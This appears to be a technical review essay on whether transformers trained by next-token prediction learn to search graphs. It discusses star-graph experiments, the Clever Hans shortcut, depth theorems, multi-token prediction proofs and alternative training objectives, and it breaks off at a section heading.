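# Whether Gradient Descent on Next-Token Prediction Teaches Transformers to Search Graphs

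## Graph search, transformers and next-token training

Graph search means finding whether one point in a network leads to another, and by what route. Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, have the capacity for it, at least on graphs of limited size. But language models are normally trained only to predict the next word or symbol, and researchers disagree about whether this teaches them a search procedure or something simpler. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reported that transformers did no better than guessing on a very simple kind of graph. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers that searched almost perfectly, though on different graphs and with different training data. Their transformers had more difficulty as the graphs got larger.

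### Graphs, paths and proofs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In an undirected graph, each edge can be followed in both directions. In a directed graph, each edge can be followed in only one. A path is a sequence of nodes with an edge from each to the next, and its length is the number of edges. Reachability is the yes-or-no problem of whether a graph contains a path from one given node to another; much of the literature calls it graph connectivity. Many experiments use a related problem, in which a path is guaranteed to exist and the model has to output its first step or the whole path.

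Simple proofs have the same shape. Saparov and colleagues give an example with five rules about someone called Alice, and each rule becomes a directed edge:

- mammal → warm-blooded
- mammal → has fur
- has fur → sheds
- warm-blooded → can shiver
- bird → warm-blooded

Proving that Alice, a mammal, can shiver means finding the path mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver. Two edges leave "mammal", one to "warm-blooded" and one to "has fur", and neither looks better until one follows it further and finds that "has fur" leads only to "sheds". The lookahead, meaning the number of edges one must examine before the correct next node is certain, is two. Because the edges are directed, no proof leads from "mammal" to "bird", although the two would be connected through "warm-blooded" if the edges had no direction.

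Saparov and colleagues chose graph search because an edge works like a rule with one premise and one conclusion. Almost any logic includes such rules, so a system that cannot chain them is unlikely to handle richer ones. A system that can chain them may still fail on richer logic, because many proofs need a rule with two premises at once, which a path through a graph does not capture. The task is also practical, since a program can generate any number of graphs with known answers, set the number of steps exactly, and name the nodes at random so that knowledge of the world does not help. The choice of symbols also seems to matter little. When the same group rewrote the edges as sentences about invented creatures ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus"), training went much as before.

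### What a transformer computes

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text, tokens are words or pieces of words, but in these experiments they are mostly node numbers. The transformer turns each token and its position into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there, so each position carries a running sum called the residual stream.

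Attention works by matching. Three learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The layer multiplies the query at position i with the key at every position j, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights:

output(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · value(j), with w(i,j) proportional to exp(query(i) · key(j))

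One such match is enough to follow an edge. Suppose one position holds node 17 and another holds the edge from 17 to 22. If the query encodes "17" and the key encodes the node where the edge begins, nearly all the attention weight goes to that edge, and its value supplies 22. A layer can run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and every position does its own lookup at the same time. Most language models have a causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could read the token it has to predict.

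The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Next-token prediction means training the model to put high probability on the token that comes next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. It is zero when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is one half. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

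For an answer several tokens long, the losses add up:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The earlier tokens r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ in this formula come from the correct answer, even where the model would have produced different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the model is used after training, it continues from its own output instead. The sum normally runs over only the answer because, as Frydenlund (2024) points out in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, the nodes in the prompt are drawn at random and can't be predicted.

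### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star graph as a minimal task that needs lookahead. From a start node, several separate chains of equal length, the arms, lead away. One arm ends in the target, and the model has to output that arm. Here is a small case with start node 12, target 22 and three arms:

- 12 → 5 → 31 → 8
- 12 → 40 → 17 → 22
- 12 → 3 → 26 → 9

A transformer takes a sequence, so the graph has to become one. The usual way is to list the edges in random order, add the query (start and target), and ask for the path:

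- edges: 31 8, 12 40, 3 26, 17 22, 12 5, 26 9, 40 17, 12 3, 5 31
- query: 12 22
- answer: 12 40 17 22

The commas here stand for separator tokens between edges. With a hundred possible node names, there are more than 10¹⁹ questions of this form, so a model cannot memorise them all.

Only the token 40 is hard to predict. The arms have the same length and structure, so nothing near the start node distinguishes 40 from 5 or 3, and a guess is right one time in three. One can find the correct arm by following every arm outwards to see which ends at 22, or by starting at 22 and going backwards, where each node has just one predecessor. The remaining nodes are easy because teacher forcing supplies the correct previous node, and a single lookup then gives the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame this Clever Hans shortcut for the failure they found.

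Arm length is the number of edges from the start node to the end of an arm, which is 3 in this example. In their experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan also count the start node, so the same graph has path length 4, and Frydenlund follows the same convention. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) leaves the start node out and would give 3.

The order of the edges affects what a causally masked model has to learn. In the list above, 40 17 comes after 17 22, so the later edge's position can attend to the earlier edge, and the model can compute there that 40 leads to 22. On another arm, 3 26 comes before 26 9, so the outer edge's position has to attend to the inner edge instead. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, observes that a causal model must therefore learn two routing rules where an unmasked model could manage with one. The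 query's position matters too, because if the query follows the edges, the model has to process the whole graph before the target appears. Frydenlund puts the query first, and Saparov and colleagues remove the causal mask. These choices change what the network has to compute, so results from different papers are not comparable until one has checked how each paper handles them.

### One edge at a time, or doubling

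In the chain v0 → v1 → … → v8, a procedure that follows one edge per layer needs eight layers to determine that v8 is reachable from v0. It reaches v1 in the first layer, v2 in the second, and v8 in the eighth.

A faster method uses all positions in parallel. Each node's position starts by storing the node that follows it. In every layer, each position looks up the node it has stored and copies what that node's position has stored.

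| Layer | Stored at v0 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| start | v1 | the edge v0 → v1 |
| 1 | v2 | the position for v1, which had stored v2 |
| 2 | v4 | the position for v2, which by then had stored v4 |
| 3 | v8 | the position for v4, which by then had stored v8 |

Three layers are enough here, whereas following one edge per layer would take eight. A real network needs slightly more in both cases, to read in the edges and read out the answer. For a chain of a thousand edges, the method needs ten layers instead of a thousand. However, every node must extend its reach in every layer, because the link from v4 to v8 has to be computed before the network has established that v4 lies on the path. Where nodes have several outgoing edges, each position stores a set of reachable nodes and the lookup joins two sets, a procedure known as path merging.

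Matrices give the same result in compact form. Number the nodes and let the adjacency matrix A have a 1 in row i, column j if an edge leads from i to j, and a 1 everywhere on the diagonal, as if each node had an edge to itself. The entry in row i, column j of the power Aᵏ then counts the walks of k steps from i to j, where standing still counts as a step. It is positive exactly when j lies within k edges of i. For the eight-edge chain, the row belonging to v0 develops like this:

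| | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 | v8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A⁴ | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A⁸ | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

The last row has an 8 under v1 because the single real move can fall on any of eight steps. The 1 under v8 is the answer to the question. Each row comes from squaring the matrix above it, so three multiplications suffice. Squaring works for the same reason as the pointer trick. Entry (i, j) of Aᵏ · Aᵏ is positive when some midpoint can be reached from i within k edges and j can be reached from there within k more.

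Attention is largely matrix multiplication, so the connection is more than an analogy. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a form of attention that multiplies three copies of the matrix in one layer, so the reach can triple rather than double.

### What the weights can represent

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use the doubling idea to prove a theorem about transformers. Their construction tracks two kinds of statement. B(i, j) holds at stage ℓ if a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. C(i, k, j) holds at stage ℓ + 1 if B(i, k) and B(k, j) both hold at stage ℓ. If C(i, k, j) holds for some midpoint k, then B(i, j) holds at stage ℓ + 1, which covers paths twice as long. One layer computes all the C statements and the next computes all the B statements. For a directed or undirected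 graph of n nodes, the network has 17 preparatory layers, then this pair of layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then one layer to read off the result.

The recipe assumes generous conditions. The prompt contains the full n × n adjacency matrix followed by n³ blank tokens, where the network can store the C statements. Some heads have a causal mask and others do not, and attention puts all its weight on the best-matching positions, split evenly among them. For the nine nodes of the chain above, the recipe requires 26 layers and 729 blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a 32-layer model could handle any graph of up to 128 nodes, and an 80-layer model about 2.1 billion. These depths are strikingly small, but even 128 nodes require about two million blank tokens, far more than anyone would put in a prompt.

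Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They proved that a transformer can simulate a cluster of computers that exchange messages in rounds, using about one layer per round. They then used known algorithms for such clusters to construct a transformer that finds the connected components of an undirected graph (the groups of nodes that can reach one another). It uses a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two nodes in the same component. It takes an ordinary list of edges as input, and its vectors can be much shorter than that input. But the proof allows arbitrary query, key, value and output functions at each position, however hard they are to compute.

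A reasonably narrow network probably can't manage with fewer layers, even with a cleverer design. Sanford and colleagues show that a much shallower narrow network would refute a standard conjecture about computer clusters, which holds that the number of rounds needed to tell one large cycle from two cycles of half the size grows with the logarithm of the size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the bound to networks with additional blank tokens, provided that the number of tokens grows only polynomially. Under common assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth solves reachability for graphs of every size.

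Frydenlund proved that transformers can express the solution to the star graph task, and according to the later paper, the number of layers needed is on the order of the logarithm of the arm length. The architecture can therefore handle an arm of four edges, so a lack of expressive power can't explain why a model with six or twelve layers fails on one.

### Whether training gets there, and how far the result carries

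A task is expressible if some setting of the weights solves it, and learnable if training reaches such a setting. The theorems above settle expressibility but do not address learnability. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction between what a network can represent and which strategies it learns. Even a model that does well on its training graphs may do badly on new kinds of graphs, because it can be right about familiar graphs for reasons unrelated to paths.

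An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that training can fail to find a solution that a transformer can express. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. On new graphs from the same source, the models almost always gave the right answer for every pair of nodes. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, the share they got entirely right fell to nearly zero. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not help. Yet the longest path in such a chain has nine edges, which is within what two layers of their simplified model can represent.

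Theory and training sometimes agree closely. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on a pointer-following task in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current token, takes the token that came after it, and repeats this k times. Their construction needs about log₂ k + 2 layers. In training, four layers were enough for k up to 4, five for k up to 8 and six for k up to 16, as the formula predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar match when they trained models to keep a running product of permutations. The depth needed grew with the logarithm of the sequence length, but they ran no such experiment on graphs.

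In both successes, the models had the help of short problems during training. The pointer-following models saw a mix of every k from 0 to 16, and the permutation models had a correct label at each position, so every long problem contained many short ones. Xu and colleagues instead train each small model on star graphs of a single arm length and score only the final answer. Results from one of these settings may therefore not hold in the other.

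### How proofs about training simplify the model

Proving what training will do is much harder than constructing weights that solve the task. In 2024, Sanford and colleagues listed a theory of how transformers learn such solutions as an open problem. Existing proofs rely on simplifications, two of which recur.

One of them is the disentangled transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where contributions from different layers overlap and are hard to separate. A disentangled transformer instead appends each output to the vector as a new block, so the origin of each block is known. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) use a version with no MLPs and a single matrix in place of the query and key matrices. Each token enters as a vector with a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere. They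 prove that this model is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer. The drawback is that, with one head per layer, the vectors double in length at every layer. In the graph version that Ye and colleagues use, a 20-node graph needs vectors of length 160 after two layers and 40,960 after ten.

The models used in the proofs have weights that one can read. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled models on sequences in which a hidden graph determined which earlier token each token depended on. Nearly all the weights stayed small, but one block of the first attention matrix grew into the hidden graph's adjacency matrix. They proved that gradient descent produces this result when the hidden graph is a tree. However, the graph was the same for every sequence, so the model could store it in its weights. A model that receives a new graph in each prompt has to learn a procedure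 instead.

The other simplification concerns the training process. Gradient descent moves in steps, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth curve:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Gradient flow is a differential equation, and mathematicians have many tools for those. They can show, for example, that one quantity grows faster than another or never passes a certain bound, without having to control the error that each finite step introduces. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient flow to show that training finds a known solution to directed reachability. The model feeds its output vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a word first, and the vector can hold many reachable nodes at once. The result depends on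 strong assumptions: the first layer already stores both ends of every edge, the attention is linear, and the value matrix is fixed in advance. In this part of the proof, the model only has to learn how strongly to match a node it has reached to the edges that leave it.

Gradient flow also does not show how many steps training will take, so even if a proof shows that the weights eventually converge, training could still take impractically long. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, studied when gradient descent stays close to the path of gradient flow. In the worst case, it leaves that path almost immediately unless the step size is exponentially small. It stays much closer for several common kinds of network whose weights start near zero, but the theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks, not transformers. Most of the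 experiments on graph search also do not use plain gradient descent. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained with AdamW, and Saparov and colleagues with Sophia, both of which rescale the step for each weight separately.

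## The objective as the obstacle

One explanation for the failure on star graphs is that the training objective itself keeps transformers from learning to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan defend this explanation and distinguish it from the more familiar complaint that small errors add up when a language model continues from its own output. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A model with this problem is still nearly always right about the next token when everything before it is correct, so a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct its errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training may never produce a model that accurate, even for problems of exactly the kind it trained on.

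### How the later nodes become too easy

In the star graph with the answer 12 40 17 22, teacher forcing lets the model predict 17 and 22 by following the edge from the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this the Clever Hans shortcut, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. More data does not discourage the shortcut, because it gives the right answer in every training example.

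The shortcut does harm because it keeps the model from learning what the later nodes could teach it. If the model had to predict the whole path from the graph and the query alone, the easiest node would be 17, the only node with an edge to 22. After learning to find 17, it could repeat the step to find 40. With teacher forcing, however, the loss on 17 and 22 falls to nearly zero as soon as the model has the shortcut. These tokens then produce almost no gradient and no longer help the model learn the route backwards from the target.

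Only the first node, 40, still requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the indecipherable token and argue that it is very hard to learn without supervision from the other tokens. They describe the solution as a chain of l operations, each chosen during training from a set C of candidates. The correct choice is always "find the node before this one". If one operation is wrong, the chain continues from an unrelated node and almost certainly ends at a wrong answer. A chain with three correct operations out of four therefore scores no better than a chain with none, so partial progress does not lower the loss. In the worst case, the learner has to try |C|^l combinations. With ten candidates, there are 10,000 possible chains for four steps and 10¹⁹ for nineteen.

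This argument concerns a learner that tries discrete programs one by one, which is not how gradient descent works. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and they list exceptions. The star graph may be one, because its solution repeats a single operation. A learner biased towards repetition would need only about |C| attempts to find it. The doubling method avoids the long chain. When the arms have length 2, the first node is also the node just before the target, so one step back is enough. The case against the objective therefore depends heavily on experiments.

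### Star graphs at chance

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch, and GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text. They also included Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, to check whether the problem was specific to transformers. Each training set contained 200,000 star graphs of one shape, with node names drawn from 100 possibilities, and the test graphs came from the same distribution. They trained the models until they fitted the training data perfectly, where possible, and ran the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data in case they learned the task late.

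The table shows the percentage of test graphs on which each model produced the entire correct path. The last two columns give results for two modified training methods.

| Arms | Arm length | Random guess | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
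| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training on graphs with up to ten arms, every model did about as well as picking an arm at random and following it to the end, and this is what the models were doing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct first node with a random neighbour of the start node, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whether or not it led to the target. GPT-Mini also completed arms of up to 39 edges almost without error once it had the correct first node. So errors did not build up along the path, and the models failed only at choosing the first node.

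GPT-2 Large stayed at chance even when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to predict only the first node. They take this as support for their view that the shortcut does harm by removing useful supervision, not by drawing the model into a bad solution. But a model that predicts one token per problem has no earlier answer tokens to exploit, so teacher forcing cannot be the direct cause of its failure. It lacks any training signal for the intermediate nodes on the path.

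### Removing the shortcut

Teacherless training restores that signal. It replaces the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens but still requires the model to predict the full path, so the model has no previous node to follow. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, this raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from chance to 99.9% on the smallest graphs, and the model still reached 98.8% with two arms of length 9. On graphs with five arms, the model learned the nodes nearest the target first and the first node last, as one would expect if it was learning to work backwards.

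The method was unreliable, though. GPT-2 Large failed completely on graphs with arms of length 19 and on graphs with 20 arms. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba on none. In most of these failures, the models could not even fit the training data. Preventing the shortcut is therefore not enough to make the task learnable. GPT-2 Large differed from the other two models in both size and earlier training, so it is unclear which difference helped.

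Bachmann and Nagarajan had more success with a simpler change, having the model write the path backwards from the target to the start, so that each node has only one possible successor in the answer. All three models scored above 96% on graphs with up to ten arms, and GPT-2 Large also succeeded with 20 arms. The training still used next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the objective causes the failure only when combined with an order that puts the hardest token first. Even in the forward order, the failure is not inevitable. Other researchers have since trained transformers to solve star graphs with the ordinary objective by making small changes to the task.

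### Predicting one token further

If the shortcut were the whole problem, next-token training should do as well as any other objective on graphs where the shortcut is useless. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this. Multi-token prediction gives one transformer several output heads. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. With k heads, the loss at position t is

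loss(t) = −(1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m = 1 to k

Here pₘ is the probability from head m, and k = 1 is ordinary next-token training. The input still contains the correct earlier tokens, so the first head can use the shortcut. But when the input ends at the start node, the second head must predict the second node of the path without seeing the first. After training, Huang and colleagues generate one token at a time using only the first head, so any improvement must come from the extra heads' effect on the shared layers. Each prompt contains its own graph, unlike in studies of multi-token prediction where the model memorises a single graph.

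The first experiments used star graphs with two arms of length 4. Models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy for every amount of data. When a second head predicted one extra token, a model with 16 million parameters reached 100% after training on 0.5 million samples. This is striking because the second head's first task is only slightly easier than the original one, since the node it has to find is one edge closer to the target.

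In the binary trees that Huang and colleagues used, every node on the way to the target has two outgoing edges, so knowing the previous node narrows the next one to two candidates without settling which is correct. Next-token training began to work on these trees and improved with more data and larger models. It still trailed multi-token prediction in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. They conclude that the extra heads in multi-token prediction do more than disable the shortcut.

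That conclusion is reasonable, but using trees changed more than just the shortcut. A model at the second node of the path has fewer edges left to examine than a model at the first, so each tree contains easier versions of the same decision. This could account for part of the improvement in next-token training. A small tree also allows only a limited number of different problems. Huang and colleagues warn that, with enough data and a large enough model, next-token training might score perfectly by memorising them all, so they put more weight on the results with less data.

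They also tried two puzzles that don't involve paths. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, here with 7 variables and 45 clauses. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
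|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token training) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

Extra heads helped far more on 3-SAT than on Countdown. On 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%, although four heads did worse than three. On Countdown, a second head made practically no difference, and seven heads added less than five percentage points. Both puzzles require some planning before the first token, so knowing that a puzzle requires planning isn't enough to predict how much extra heads will help.

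### A two-layer circuit that works backwards

To find out why an extra head helps, Huang and colleagues analysed the smallest possible star graph, with two arms of length 2, in a two-layer disentangled transformer. They write each edge as two tokens and end the prompt with the target followed by the start node. In one example, the edges are 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, the target is 0 and the start node is 3, so the model should answer 6.

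| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Copied by layer 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

In the first layer, every position attends to the position just before it and copies its token. Position 10, where the model has to answer, copies the target, 0. Position 4 holds the 0 from an edge and copies the 6 at the other end of that edge.

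In the second layer, the 0 that position 10 has copied matches the tokens at positions 4 and 9. A negative weight rules out position 9, which only repeats the query, so position 10 attends to position 4 and receives the 6 that position 4 copied in the first layer. In effect, the model has started at the target and followed an edge backwards.

The weights for this circuit are simple. Let Z be the matrix whose row t has a 1 in the slot for the token at position t. The attention scores in each layer come from a matrix

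A = Z W₀ Zᵀ + W₁

where W₀ compares tokens and W₁ compares positions. If S₁ and S₂ are the attention weights of the two layers, then

S₁ = softmax(A₁) and S₂ = softmax(S₁A₂)

with the causal mask applied in both. The next-token head outputs the last row of S₂S₁Z, and the extra head outputs the last row of S₁Z. For the first layer, Huang and colleagues set W₀ to zero and give W₁ a large value γ wherever a position meets the one before it. For the second layer, they set W₀ to γ times the identity matrix, so that equal tokens match, and put −γ in row 9, column 9 of W₁ to rule out the repeated target. Position 10 then puts a share e^γ / (e^γ + 9) of its first-layer attention on position 9. For γ = 10, this is already more than 99.9%.

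The circuit finds the first node but does not complete the path. When the model predicts the next node, position 9 still holds the target, so the same steps lead to 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues note this error and argue that it produces only an exponentially small gradient, so training would leave the circuit intact. That argument fails because the derivative of −log p contains the factor 1/p, and p is also exponentially small here, so the two effects cancel and a substantial gradient can remain. Their theorems about training avoid the problem only because they exclude this easier prediction.

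### How the extra head trains the circuit

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow can find the circuit in two phases. The first phase uses only the loss of the extra head, which predicts the token after next, in this case the target. This head reads only from the first layer, so its gradient does not pass through the second layer, and it does not matter that the second layer has not learned anything yet.

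The target is always at position 9, right before the position where the model answers. It also appears once among the eight tokens of the edge list, and the proof treats each of those places as equally likely. Let p be the attention that position 10 pays to position 9, and c the attention it pays to each of the first eight positions. The extra head then gives the target a probability of p + c. Write w(k) for the score that a position assigns to the position k places before it. On average over the graphs, the scores change as follows:

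dw(1)/dt = p/(p + c) − p

dw(k)/dt = (1/8) · c/(p + c) − c, for k from 2 to 9

At the start all ten positions receive equal attention, so p and c are both 0.1. The score for the preceding position rises at a rate of 0.4, while the others fall at 0.0375. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap keeps growing without limit. In the end each position attends only to the one before it, which is what the first layer of the circuit requires.

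In the second phase, they freeze the first layer and train the second on the loss for the first node of the path. The model gets this node right whenever position 10 attends to the target's place in the edge list. Gradient flow strengthens the match between equal tokens and drives the score for the repeated target at position 9 towards minus infinity. This phase uses an ordinary next-token loss, so according to the proof, the model can learn the second half of the circuit from next-token training alone, once something else has put the first half in place.

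### Why the next-token gradient goes astray

Ordinary next-token training has no extra head, so the first layer can learn only through the second. With all weights at zero, the second layer attends equally to all ten positions, and the model's output is the average of what the first layer brought to those positions. The quickest way to raise the probability of the correct answer is for the first layer to bring that answer directly to more positions.

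In the example, the answer is 6. Position 9 holds the target, 0, and can never hold the answer. If position 10 attended more to position 9, it would attend less to the edge list, where the 6 is, and the immediate loss would rise. Attending to the preceding position becomes useful only when the second layer can match the copied 0 with the 0 in the edge list, which it cannot do yet.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let μ be the probability that the averaged output gives to the correct first node. At the start, position r divides its attention equally among the r tokens it can see. They compute how μ changes with each score, on average over the graphs:

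- Positions 1 to 8 contribute nothing, because the answer is equally likely to be at any place they can see.
- Position 9 contributes 1/648 for every distance k.
- Position 10 contributes −1/100 for k = 1 and 1/400 for every greater distance.

Since the output is an average over ten positions, this gives

dμ/dw(1) = (1/10)(1/648 − 1/100) < 0

dμ/dw(k) = (1/10)(1/648 + 1/400) > 0, for k from 2 to 9

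They conclude that gradient descent lowers the score for the preceding position and raises all the others, the opposite of what the circuit needs.

The proof concerns two layers that are useful only together, so neither gets a clear training signal while the other is untrained. This difficulty differs from the one Bachmann and Nagarajan described, because the proof considers only the loss on the first node and so does not involve the Clever Hans shortcut. This fits the failure of GPT-2 Large when it was trained on the first node alone.

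### How far the theorems reach

Huang and colleagues prove their results for a ten-token input and arms of length 2. This is an odd test of planning, because a model can solve graphs with such short arms without lookahead, by returning the node next to the target. Xu and colleagues leave these graphs out of their experiments for that reason, and Bachmann and Nagarajan also expect a model to learn them easily. Yet when Huang and colleagues ran experiments, the minimal two-layer model failed with next-token training and succeeded with one extra head, so the theorem does describe a real difficulty for that model. The obstacle clearly does not stop every transformer, though, since Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer with next-token loss and found that it learned most star graphs with arms of length 3, which are harder.

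Several assumptions help produce the clean result. The weights start at exactly zero, whereas ordinary transformers start with small random weights, so their second layer is never perfectly uniform. Huang and colleagues also fix the first layer's token-comparison weights at zero and decide in advance which layer each output head reads. They base these choices on patterns in trained models, but the extra head bypasses the second layer because they built it that way. In an ordinary transformer, all the heads read the sum of every layer's contributions.

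The proof also relies on the scores w(k) depending only on distance. The extra head's loss affects only the attention of position 10, but the circuit needs the same behaviour at position 4, which it gets only because all positions share their scores. Many modern transformers encode relative distance, so the assumption is not far-fetched, but a model with a separate score for each pair of positions would not learn the whole first layer this way. The proof also trains the two phases separately, whereas in practice both losses act on both layers from the beginning.

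The theorem about next-token training describes only the direction of the gradient at the starting point, not where training ends up, and even that direction is less certain than it looks. The loss is −log μ, so each graph's contribution should be divided by its own μ. The proof divides by a single value for all graphs, although μ is larger when the answer appears early in the edge list. The answer appears twice in the list, and random edge order allows twelve combinations of places. Averaging over these twelve with the correct weights gives a slightly positive initial push on w(1) of about 0.008, roughly fifty times weaker than the extra head's push of 0.4. It is safer to conclude that next-token training gives the first layer almost no useful signal at the start, while the extra head gives it a strong one.

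An experiment with a standard transformer supports this weaker conclusion. Huang and colleagues trained a model with eight layers and 25 million parameters on a million star graphs with five arms of length 4. Next-token training reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but only 20% on new ones, which is chance. When the model predicted three tokens at once, it reached 100% on both. When choosing the first node, the successful model attended mainly to the target, in layers 3 and 4, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. The successful model's attention is consistent with working backwards, but any correct method has to use the target somehow, so the pattern does not show that the model runs the two-layer circuit.

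### Other objectives

Other changes to the objective also help, which strengthens the case that the loss matters. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict tokens in any order by hiding a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and having the model fill them in from the rest. Sometimes the later nodes of a path are visible and the earlier ones are hidden, so the model directly practices working backwards. On star graphs with two arms, models trained this way reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for next-token training.

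Kitouni and colleagues also tried next-token training on each sequence together with its reversed copy, but accuracy stayed at 49%. Practice in writing the path backwards evidently did not help the model write it forwards. The any-order models had a different architecture, with a separate encoder and decoder, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used that architecture for all the objectives. However, any-order models have a harder task, because they must predict from arbitrary parts of a sequence. In the tests on recalling facts, models took much longer to learn the backward direction than the forward one.

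Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, keep the next-token loss and add a second loss that measures how well a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if both losses reach their ideal values, each state contains everything from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. For a star graph, the state just before the first node would then have to determine the entire path. However, the proof assumes that the model predicts the next token perfectly, which training fails to achieve on star graphs, so it does not guarantee that training will produce such a model.

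*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces latent lookahead, which gives the model extra computation as well as a different loss. Before answering, the model feeds its internal state back in as input several times. Training teaches each of these hidden steps to predict one of the coming tokens. The hidden steps can all attend to one another, so the model can revise its first prediction in light of the later ones. A two-layer transformer trained this way scored 91.8% on ProsQA, where the model has to decide which of two nodes is reachable from a given node. Next-token training scored 80.5%, and adding the same number of blank pause tokens, which provide extra computation but no lookahead, gave 82.5%.

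The gain over pause tokens suggests that the training signal matters, but the hidden steps, unlike pause tokens, also run one after another. To separate the two effects, Noci and colleagues ran the same hidden steps on Sudoku puzzles and trained only the last of them. This beat next-token training, and training all the steps on future tokens improved the results further, so both the computation and the objective contributed. Fine-tuning existing language models to use latent lookahead gave mixed results on mathematics and logic, roughly equal to those of ordinary training.

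## The design of the task as the obstacle

In two papers, Frydenlund argues that transformers fail on star graphs mainly because of how the task is set up. During training, the prompt and the earlier nodes of the correct answer together reveal so much that the model gets almost no practice following an arm. Small changes to the task restore that practice, and ordinary transformers can then learn the task from next-token prediction with teacher forcing, at least on small graphs.

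### First attempts to make the task learnable

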